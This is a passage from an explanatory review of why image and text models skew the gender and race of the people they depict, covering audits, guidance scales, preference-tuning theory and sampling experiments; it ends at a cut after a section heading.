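With only 25 images per group, small differences in the ranking mean little. A single image shifts the score by about six points, so Gen-4's lead over GPT Image 1 amounts to three images. Titan refused nine of the prompts for male-dominated jobs, so that half of its score is based on only 16 images. The gap between Nova Canvas and the rest is too wide to dismiss as an effect of the small sample. Contreras, who works for the company that makes the testing software, thinks the most likely cause is a safeguard that rewrites prompts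 or filters images, in which case the audit measured the whole product and not just the model.

### Race, and people with no occupation

Imagen 4 Fast comes close to matching the workforce on Contreras's gender score, but not on race. Mucher and colleagues tested Imagen 4 Fast, Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on 150 prompts, each naming an occupation, a place or a surname. They requested 100 images per prompt and compared the results with US census data. In the occupation prompts, Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people by 20%.

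All three models produced too few images of Black people compared with the census. The classifier labelled only 172 of about 15,000 Imagen 4 Fast images as Black, and the model fell short of the census figure for every prompt where the real Black share was above 5%. The text models that invented worker profiles also produced too few Black people. The average total-variation distance from the census was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion, which produced too many images of Asian people in jobs such as chief executive and actor.

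The results for Hispanic people are much less reliable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the images, and it often chose "Hispanic" where the two human checkers chose "White". The checkers also disagreed with each other about this group more than about other groups.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used prompts that named no occupation and made 400 images per model for each of four phrases. Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated women 94% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated men 71% of the time. The classifier labeled more than 95% of each model's people as White. Wording strongly affected the results for OpenAI's model, with "a human being" producing 99% men and "someone" producing 73% women. Both phrases have the same ordinary base rate, so testing a single wording can badly misrepresent a model's defaults. Gupta and Brown also found that results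 varied more between wordings in SD 3 Medium than in SD 1.5.

### Gaps in the evidence on current products

OpenAI released a new image model on 4 November 2026, and people now make 4 billion images a week with its products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). A search in early December 2026 found no audit of the gender or race of the people this model draws by default, and none comparing its recent predecessors, GPT Image 2 and 2.5, or Google's Nano Banana 2 and Nano Banana Pro, with labour data. The newest occupational results for an OpenAI model are for GPT Image 1, and come from Contreras's 75 images and another 100 by Gupta and Brown. In Gupta and Brown's images, the five occupations averaged 70% men, compared with 84% for the Stable Diffusion versions.

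One large audit covers several of these newer products, but it measures attractiveness. Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested 27 generators, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. The prompts specified sex and race, so the results don't show which sex or race the generators would produce by default, but the prompts never mentioned looks. Human raters scored the faces from all 23 generators with enough rated images as more attractive than photographs of real people, by 0.3 to 2.1 points on a seven-point scale. A generator can therefore differ from the real population in a trait that a count of men and women would miss.

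### How guidance works

One cause of these skewed proportions is a setting that controls how closely an image follows its prompt. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove some of it at each step until a picture remains. In *classifier-free guidance*, the network makes two predictions at every step, one with the user's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software treats the difference between them as the effect of the prompt, and multiplies it:

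$$\text{guided} = \text{unprompted} + w\,(\text{prompted} - \text{unprompted})$$

The number *w* is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the result is simply the prompted prediction. The defaults are much higher. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists them as 7.5 for SD 1.5, 7.0 for SD 3 and 4.0 for FLUX.2. Higher values make images clearer and closer to the prompt, but less varied.

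Each prediction corresponds to a gradient of log-probability, meaning the direction in which a noisy image would become more probable. In those terms, the guided prediction is

$$\nabla\log p(x) + w\,\big[\nabla\log p(x\mid\text{prompt}) - \nabla\log p(x)\big]$$

This is the gradient of the logarithm of a new distribution, which is proportional to

$$p(x\mid\text{prompt})\left(\frac{p(x\mid\text{prompt})}{p(x)}\right)^{w-1}$$

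Guidance thus favours images that are much more common with the prompt than without it. For the prompt "an engineer", these include images with hard hats and blueprints. They also include images of men, if men make up a larger share of the engineers the model generates than of the people it generates in general.

To apply this to gender, suppose that the ratio in brackets is the same for all images of men, and the same for all images of women. Let *m* be the share of men given the prompt and *b* the share without it. The odds of a man after guidance are then

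$$\left(\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\right)^{w-1}$$

If 80% of the people generated are men with the prompt and 50% are men without it, guidance with w = 2 raises the odds of a man to 4² = 16 to 1, or 94%. When the unprompted mix is even, as it is here, the formula is the same as the one for sharpening by temperature, with k = w. If the unprompted share of men is 40% instead, the odds are higher by a factor of 0.6/0.4, which makes them 24 to 1, or 96%.

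| Men without a prompt | Men with the prompt (w = 1) | w = 2 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 91% | 99% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% | 26% |

As the last two rows show, guidance exaggerates the difference between the mix a prompt produces and the model's unprompted mix. It can reverse a majority, which sharpening a two-group distribution never does. If a model draws women in 61% of images without a prompt and 55% for some occupation, a guidance scale of 4 would lower the share of women for that occupation to 37%.

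Sampling follows the formula only roughly. The software applies guidance to noisy intermediate images, and blurring a distribution before raising it to a power gives a different result from blurring it afterward. Images of the same gender also differ in how well they fit the prompt, and the network's predictions aren't exact. At w = 7.5, the formula would raise a share of 80% men to more than 99.99%, but Gupta and Brown used that scale throughout and still got both men and women for many occupations.

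### Measured effects of guidance and sampling

To measure how much the proportions change with guidance, Kim and colleagues generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales on each of three models. On FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 points between scales of 1 and 5. Most of the change happened at low scales, so switching between two fairly high settings may make little difference.

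They then took the 25 occupations with US labour statistics, used four wordings for each, and compared low guidance with high guidance. On FLUX.2, higher guidance increased the share of the real-world majority gender in 96% of the cases where that majority was male, but in only 40% of the cases where it was female. Among the cases that increased, the average rise was 18 points for men and 13 for women. SD 3 showed a weaker version of this pattern, with increases in 75% of male-majority cases and 71% of female-majority cases, and average rises of 8 and 5 points. With about 50 cases in each group, the difference between 75% and 71% could easily be chance.

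The formula may explain the asymmetry. Kim and colleagues estimated the unprompted mix by finding the proportions that guidance leaves unchanged, which were about 61% women on SD 3 and 63% on FLUX.2. An evenly split occupation has a larger share of men than this, so guidance pushes it further towards men. This may also contribute to the surplus of men that Contreras found in mixed jobs, although the commercial models' internal settings aren't public.

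Kim and colleagues tested the explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards "male", which moved the balance points to 52% and 50%. The difference in amplification between the two sides fell from 3.8 points to 0.3 on SD 3 and from 8.2 to 4.7 on FLUX.2. Something else must therefore account for more than half of the original difference on FLUX.2.

The proposed correction, StayFair, adjusts the empty prompt for each occupation. On FLUX.2, it cut the variation across guidance scales from 15.9 points to 8.4, with almost no change in image-quality scores. But most of the imbalance remained, with occupations averaging 36 points from an even split at their worst scale, down from 44. Some of this imbalance may reflect the real makeup of the occupations, since the measure's target is an even split rather than labour data.

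The number of sampling steps also matters, along with guidance. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small diffusion models on data with a known imbalance, such as handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 90% of cases. The same trained model could produce a smaller imbalance than its training data at low guidance with few steps, and a larger one at high guidance.

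Roos and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" with different numbers of denoising steps. As the number rose from 6 to 250, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about 1 in 20 lawyers to 1 in 77. The image-quality score stopped improving well before the share of men stopped rising. They suspect that the numerical errors from taking few steps push some images towards rarer results, but they did not test this directly. They also expected extra noise during generation to produce rare images more often, but in the digit experiments it produced them less often.

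An audit's result therefore applies to a model at particular settings. Gupta and Brown used 30 steps and the same guidance scale for all four versions, which makes the comparison consistent but may not match how people run each version.

### The caption objection

Guidance is a reason to expect amplification, but Seshadri and colleagues argue that much of the amplification reported for Stable Diffusion comes from comparing short prompts with training captions that are worded differently. When they left out captions that state a gender and chose ones worded like the prompts, average amplification fell from 12.6 points to 4.4.

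Gender words account for only part of the mismatch. In the captions, "president" often means the head of a company or a sports team, but the model usually generates an image of a head of state. Captions also mention clothing, activities and places, which can indicate gender indirectly.

The most direct test used the training captions themselves as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.7 points. This figure understates the model's tendency to amplify, because 60% of captions state a gender and the model only has to follow them, which it did 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.1 points. Even these captions often contain details that make the person's gender clear, so guidance probably has little room to exaggerate.

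The objection seriously weakens the claim that Stable Diffusion greatly distorts what it learned, but some amplification remains. After both corrections, occupation prompts beginning "A portrait photo of" still showed 8.7 points of amplification, while those beginning "A photo of the face of" showed 1.1. The remaining amplification was statistically significant for two of the four prompt wordings. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations whose majority differed between the training images and the output, so their averages don't cover reversals.

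The objection largely doesn't apply to the experiments on guidance. Kim and colleagues compared the same model and prompts at different guidance scales, so caption wording can't explain the change. In their digit experiments, Roos and colleagues used the same labels for training and generation and still found amplification at high guidance.

Comparisons with the workforce also remain valid, because they don't depend on the training data. Users do write short prompts, and if 22% of the social workers in the resulting images are women, the images misrepresent the occupation regardless of how the training images were captioned. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy. If a model already matches the gender ratio of the training images whose captions don't mention gender, lowering the guidance scale won't bring its output to the real base rate, and developers would have to change the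 data, the captions or the model.

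## The theory of why preference training favours majorities

Guidance is specific to image generators, so it can't explain why text models give nearly every worker in an occupation the same gender. The main theoretical explanation for text models is preference tuning. Several papers prove that it can turn a modest majority preference among raters into near-unanimous output. Applying this result to the majority gender in an occupation, such as men in engineering, requires the further assumption that raters prefer familiar text.

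### What the training maximises

If RLHF only maximised the reward model's score (the *reward*), it would push the language model towards answers that exploit errors in the scoring. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the *starting model*, the version that existed before this stage:

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here π is the output distribution of the model in training, and π_start is that of the starting model. The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far π has moved from π_start. It is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers the new model gives. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

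That penalty is small. If the starting model makes 80% of its engineers men and training raises this to 100%, each story with a male engineer becomes 1.25 times as likely, and the divergence is ln 1.25, or 0.22. With β = 0.1, the penalty for removing every woman is 0.022 units of reward.

To see how little that is, one needs the *Bradley–Terry model*, the standard assumption about how rewards relate to raters' choices. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

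$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The gap between two outputs' rewards is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer stories about men, the gap is ln(55/45), or 0.20. Switching the remaining fifth of the stories from women to men then raises the average reward by 0.04, nearly twice the penalty.

### The optimum

The best possible output distribution under this objective has an exact formula:

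$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine the two formulas. If a share *p* of raters prefers one of two answers, the optimal model gives it with a probability proportional to

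$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, which means raising raters' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. With equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, an 80/20 preference gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. The table gives the preferred answer's resulting share when the starting model is evenly split.

| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
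|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | virtually 100% |

The result also holds for more than two answers if *p* is the share of people who like an answer best and a single set of rewards can describe everyone's choices. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour one policy and 20%, 15% and 10% favour the other three. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting probabilities, the optimal model would recommend the most popular policy 99.996% of the time.

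Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had already described the extreme version of this, which they call *preference collapse*. With no penalty, a model whose raters split 51/49 gives the majority's answer every time. But they attribute more of the bias to the starting model. Even at β = 1, where the exponent disappears, the output matches raters' preferences only if the starting model gives both answers equal probability. If 70% of raters prefer an answer that the starting model already gives 80% of the time, the optimal model gives it 90% of the time.

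### Raters' preferences are not base rates

When raters compare a story about a male engineer with one about a female engineer, *p* in these formulas is the share of raters who prefer the first story, not the 80% of engineers who are men. The frequency of male engineers enters the formulas only through the starting model, which learned it from text, and the exponent 1/β doesn't apply to that model's probabilities. If raters like both stories equally, a starting split of 80/20 stays at 80/20 for any β.

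The same formula can reverse a majority. If 55% of raters prefer the story about a woman, preference tuning at β = 0.1 raises the share of women from 20% to 65%. Thaler and colleagues found that the share of women among OLMo's architects, drafters and engineers rose from 12% to 70%. If preference tuning at β = 0.1 had caused the whole rise, only 57% of raters would have to have preferred the stories about women.

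Intermediate proportions are also sensitive to small changes in raters' preferences. If a model starts from 20% women, parity requires 53.5% of raters to prefer women at β = 0.1 and 50.3% at β = 0.01. At that lower β, the model would already produce 93% women if 51% of raters preferred them. A developer could therefore hardly obtain a particular mix by adjusting raters' preferences.

Raters also judge whole answers, so training can favour a gender that happens to appear alongside something else they like. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Across 100 stories, it often repeated the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. Both of the examples they give are about a "Dr. Amelia". This could happen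 even if raters didn't care about the doctor's gender. If stories with that name scored slightly higher for some unrelated reason, training would have made both the name and the gender more common.

### Typicality bias

So far, nothing in the theory sharpens the starting distribution itself. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose the missing link: *typicality bias*, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They base it on findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer. Since a language model gives high probability to text that resembles its training data, they use the logarithm of the starting model's probability as a measure of familiarity:

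$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{start}}(y)$$

The first term is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels out.) Inserting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels and only the power γ remains. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the starting distribution becomes sharper even if the reward model has learned raters' preferences perfectly. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, γ is 2, and a starting split of 80/20 becomes 94/6.

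To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They tested whether the more probable answer in each pair got the higher helpfulness score. It did more often than chance, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of getting the higher helpfulness score.

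The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but the estimate of 0.57 comes from the average per token. For an answer of *L* tokens, the average is the total divided by *L*, so the power becomes 1 + α/(βL). Leaving out *L* would give a γ of 6.7 at β = 0.1, which would turn 80/20 into 99.99% men. The next table applies the corrected power to a choice between two equally long and equally useful answers, one about a man with a starting probability of 80% and one about a woman with 20%.

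| Length of answer | γ at β = 0.1 | Share of men | γ at β = 0.01 | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 6.7 | 99.99% | 58 | virtually 100% |
| 10 tokens | 1.57 | 90% | 6.7 | 99.99% |
| 100 tokens | 1.06 | 81% | 1.57 | 90% |
| 500 tokens | 1.01 | 80% | 1.11 | 82% |

So the measured bias could make very short answers almost uniform, but it would barely change a full-length story unless β is very small. This doesn't refute the mechanism, because a real reward model might respond to the familiarity of a single name more strongly than an average suggests. But the published estimate of α can't establish how much of the sharpening in the audits comes from typicality bias.

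Some of the apparent bias that α measures may be a reasonable preference for better writing. Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or organisation, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. These comparisons don't hold correctness fixed, and GPT-4, rather than people, labelled one of the datasets.

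AI judges also seem to prefer predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work showing that a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is a preference for any text it finds easy to predict. The paper itself found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely changed its preferences as a judge. This is mildly reassuring for developers who might worry about a loop in which post-training also makes models prefer predictable text when they judge the next model.

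Like temperature, the power γ acts on individual answers, not on gender. In the earlier example of ten men's names and one woman's name that is more likely than any of them, a γ of 3 raises the probability of the woman's name from 20% to 61%. Typicality bias can therefore reverse a majority as well as enlarge it, even if no rater prefers women.

### A narrow target, even with perfect training

One might hope that better optimisation would restore the lost variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that it often can't, because the distribution that training aims at is itself narrow. They compare any two answers under the optimum:

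$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

When two answers start out equally likely, a small difference in reward produces an enormous difference in probability. At β = 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Unlimited computing power and flawless data would only bring the model closer to these probabilities, because they are what training aims for.

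When two answers earn equal rewards, training doesn't change the ratio between their probabilities. In mathematics and programming, every correct solution typically earns a reward of 1, so a correct but unusual solution stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was before training, and lowering β doesn't change that. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of narrow output. For demographic defaults, it means that training preserves the starting model's imbalance rather than exaggerating it.

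Changing the penalty doesn't reliably fix the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence can still produce a narrow target, although many researchers expected the swap to preserve more variety. Xiao and colleagues prove that the starting model's bias remains if a developer replaces the KL divergence with any of a broad family of alternatives.

### Does maximising reward cause collapse by itself?

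Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim. They argue that maximising average reward leads to collapse without any typicality bias, because a model practises its common answers more often than its rare ones. In a simplified model with one adjustable score per outcome, they show that the ratio between outcomes *i* and *j* changes during training at the rate

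$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its *advantage*, meaning its reward minus the current average reward.

Suppose a model writes good stories about male engineers 64% of the time, good stories about female engineers 16% of the time, and bad stories the remaining 20%. Good stories get a reward of 1 and bad ones 0. The average reward is 0.8, so every good story has an advantage of 0.2. The update is 0.128 for stories about men (0.64 × 0.2) and 0.032 for stories about women (0.16 × 0.2). Stories about men therefore become more common relative to stories about women, even though raters like both equally, and this larger lead makes the next update for men larger still.

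Sinha and colleagues overstate their case when they say that this doesn't depend on unequal rewards. If every outcome gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and their equation gives no drift. The probabilities of equally good outcomes diverge only while the model still produces worse ones. The derivation also has no KL penalty. With one, the optimum keeps equally good answers in their starting ratio, so long enough training should undo the drift. The argument is therefore better read as describing training before it reaches the optimum.

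Their experiments suggest that the effect matters in practice. In one, an agent moved through a grid to one of two endpoints with equal rewards. Of the 42 routes, 35 (83%) led to the first endpoint and 7 (17%) to the second. Early in standard training the agent reached both endpoints, but by the end nearly all of its journeys led to the first. In another experiment, they trained a small language model, this time with a KL penalty, on three kinds of puzzle with many valid answers. After standard training, the model found 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. Dividing each reward by the outcome's frequency in the batch raised these figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. The comparison didn't include the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much variety standard training had removed.

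### Where the theory is weakest

The optimal model never collapses completely, because if rewards are finite, the formula gives some probability to every answer that the starting model could give. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) cite the KL penalty as protection against mode collapse in their system. But a nonzero probability can still be too small to preserve useful variety. In the earlier example, the 20% of raters would get their preferred answer only about once in a million requests.

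A more serious problem is that real training may stop far from the optimum. Developers often stop early, which should leave more variety than the formula implies. Limited sampling, however, reduces variety. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that correct answers which are already likely have a better chance of receiving any reinforcement, because training can only reward answers that the model produces. If the model writes eight stories per request, a type of story with a probability of 20% is missing from 17% of batches, and one with a probability of 2% is missing from 85%.

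Gai and colleagues also blame a second bias. They prove that each correct answer gains probability in proportion to what it had before, but such gains leave the ratios among correct answers unchanged. In the engineer example, men rise from 64% to 80% and women from 16% to 20%, so men gain four times as much but remain four times as common. Only the unequal chance of being sampled makes the common answer more dominant among the correct ones.

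The formula is also less certain to hold for DPO than for RLHF. Slocum and colleagues' proof assumes that the two methods share an optimum. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows that they do so only under a certain condition and that DPO otherwise converges to a different distribution. According to *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), DPO's optimum generally has no explicit formula and depends partly on how developers sampled the answers that raters compared.

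Some collapses have nothing to do with raters' tastes. *ECHO* (2026) traces a loss of vocabulary to a shift in the model's final internal state that affects preferred and rejected answers alike. Training compares the two answers, so it barely penalises a change common to both, and the shift grows until it pushes one token above those the model would otherwise have chosen. Adding a penalty for the shift prevented the collapse. This failure is much cruder than a missing gender, but it shows that narrow output doesn't prove the raters' preferences were narrow.

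Favouring the majority is sometimes right. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the dataset they used, and that much of this is probably random error. If one answer in each pair really is better and raters err independently, a 37% disagreement rate means each rater is right about 76% of the time. A model that matched the raters would then give the worse answer in 24% of cases, while the optimum at β = 0.1 would almost never do so. This defence doesn't extend to questions without a better answer, such as the gender of an invented engineer, because a rater who prefers the less popular story hasn't made an error.

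### What experiments can check

For two answers, the pieces combine into one equation:

$$\text{log-odds after training} = \gamma \times \text{log-odds before} + \frac{\text{gap in true reward}}{\beta}$$

The theory separates exaggeration from a uniform shift. Typicality bias determines the slope γ, while a general preference for stories about women would move every occupation by the same amount in log-odds. Researchers could estimate both effects by regressing a model's shares after preference tuning on its shares before, across many occupations. The comparison has to be with the starting model, because the theory makes no prediction about the workforce.

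Training the same starting model at several values of β would be a stricter test. Halving β should double both the shift and the amount by which the slope exceeds 1, if training gets close to the optimum. Choosing preference pairs whose answers are equally typical should bring the slope back towards 1 but leave the shift in place. If raters respond to average familiarity per token, as in Zhang and colleagues' estimate, short answers should sharpen much more than long ones.

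The theory also implies that variety should disappear mainly during preference tuning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites a 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues that casts some doubt on this, because it found that much of the loss occurs during instruction tuning. Typicality bias also does not explain why some models' output is too varied, a fault that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) treats alongside collapse. Under the theory, the distribution over equally useful answers could become flatter than the starting model's only if γ were below 1, which would mean that raters prefer unfamiliar text.

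## Experiments on whether models can sample from a distribution they know

If a model makes every engineer a man, it may lack the information that some engineers are women, or it may have that information but not use it when writing a single story. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, separated these possibilities with a much simpler task. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and sent the request 200 times in separate calls at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o answered A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single response, it gave 70% and 30%.

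When the researchers swapped the percentages, GPT-4o answered B 200 times, so a preference for the letter A doesn't explain its earlier answers. The model also took some account of the numbers. When told to split its answers evenly between 1 and 5 and never give 2, 3 or 4, it gave 1 every time, avoiding the excluded answers but failing to produce the even split. *Failure to Mix* (2025) gradually raised the requested probability of the answer "1" from 0 to 1. In Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, the actual share of "1" answers jumped in nearly a single step.

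Jang and colleagues also tried seven changes to the prompt, such as telling GPT-4o about its past errors or showing it 20 sample answers in the right proportions. Over five targets, the average total-variation distance was between 0.43 and 0.52 for all seven, compared with 0.52 for the plain prompt and 0.03 for descriptions. One prompt told GPT-4o to write down a random number between 0 and 1, then answer A if it was below 0.7. This would give the right proportions if the numbers were uniformly random, but all the numbers GPT-4o wrote for this target lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when the researchers ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52%.

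GPT-4o could produce a list of 20 answers in the right proportions, but it failed when asked for a list of one, just as it did when asked for a single answer. A model can keep count when its earlier answers are in its context. The items came in nearly the same order in every list, so GPT-4o was composing a list with the right totals rather than making 20 random draws. This doesn't help 20 users in separate conversations, because each gets the equivalent of the first item.

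The same researchers then tested five other models.

| Model | Most frequent answer, 70/30 target | Most frequent answer, 50/30/20 target | Favourite "random" number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 42 (78% of calls) |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 95% | 73 (11%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 47 (100%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 53 (89%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 66% | 42 (91%) |
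| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99% | 72% | 1 (33%) |

The word "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong for GPT-5.4, which came within seven percentage points of the 70/30 target. But it did badly with three options, so it doesn't have a general ability to sample.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, found similarly large differences between models. They told seven models to choose at random among equally good options, 50 times for each of 200 tasks, with explicit reasoning turned off. On the English text tasks, the entropy of the choices ranged from 11% of the maximum for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 78% for Kimi K2.5. In Chinese, Kimi's figure fell to 18%.

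### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

Before the software draws a token, the model gives every token a score, and the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. In the 70/30 test, A led B by 14.75, which makes A about 2.5 million times as likely. The target needs a gap of only ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Since temperature divides the gap, the temperature that would produce a 70/30 split is

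$$T = \frac{14.75}{0.85} \approx 17$$

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum of 2. At that setting the gap is still 7.4, and B would appear about once in 1,600 calls.

The instruction to mix widened the gap. Without it, A led by 6.5, or about 665 to 1. The percentages seem to have worked as a hint about which answer was correct.

Removing the limit on temperature wouldn't solve the problem, because a high temperature also raises the probability of every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are 100,000 other tokens, each with a score 30 below A's. At a temperature of 1, their combined probability is about one in a hundred million. At 17, each is roughly a sixth as likely as A, so their combined probability is more than 15,000 times A's and nearly every response is nonsense. The right temperature also depends on the request. For the 50/30/20 target, the gap between the top two answers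 required a temperature of about 7.

*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme version of this problem across 14 models. A few acceptable tokens hold most of the probability, and the rest are scattered among unacceptable tokens in a long tail. Raising the temperature therefore adds errors before it adds much variety. In one example, GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city.

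### Which training stage narrows the output

Jang and colleagues compared base models with tuned versions from the same families. Averaged over five targets, the distance from the target rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the tuned version for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. All three base models still missed both of the targets with unequal shares among five options by more than 0.20. On the 70/30 target, the tuned Llama did better than its base model, with a distance of 0.02 compared with 0.15.

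Preference tuning can't be the whole cause, because Mistral's developers describe its post-training as instruction tuning without RLHF. OLMo-2's developers released a version from every training stage, and its distance from the targets rose at each one, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference tuning and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Instruction tuning accounts for about two-fifths of the total rise, and preference tuning for slightly more. But each stage started from the result of the one before, so these figures don't show what preference tuning would do to a base model directly.

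A further complication is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt and the tuned ones saw none. The next experiment removed this difference. The researchers subtracted a base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the tuned model's, and added back a fraction α of the difference:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

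With the same prompt throughout, Qwen2.5's distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.291 at 0.5, 0.459 at 1 and 0.519 at 1.25, a setting that exaggerates the tuning beyond the released model. For OLMo-2, instruction tuning had almost no effect at α = 0.25, but the distance then rose to 0.317 at 1 and 0.410 at 1.25.

Additional training isn't harmful in itself. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained further on trillions of tokens of non-instruction text, and its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

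The theory of preference tuning doesn't cover the damage from instruction tuning, but that damage has a simple explanation. If each request in the training examples comes with one response, the training loss is lowest when the model gives that response with certainty. Varied examples should therefore do less harm than uniform ones.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide some evidence for this. They followed three versions of Olmo 3 7B that share a base model, generated 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

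| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think learned from the written reasoning of only two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, trained on responses from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety before preference tuning removed much of that gain. The same kind of training can therefore narrow a model a lot or a little depending on the examples, although the comparison is imperfect because the two models had different starting points. RL-Zero was trained without either kind of tuning and kept nearly all its variety, but it solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

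In creative writing, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of that preference may come from a bias toward predictable text, which other researchers have found in AI judges. But base models often write badly, and few users would want to go back to them for variety.

### Whether the knowledge survives

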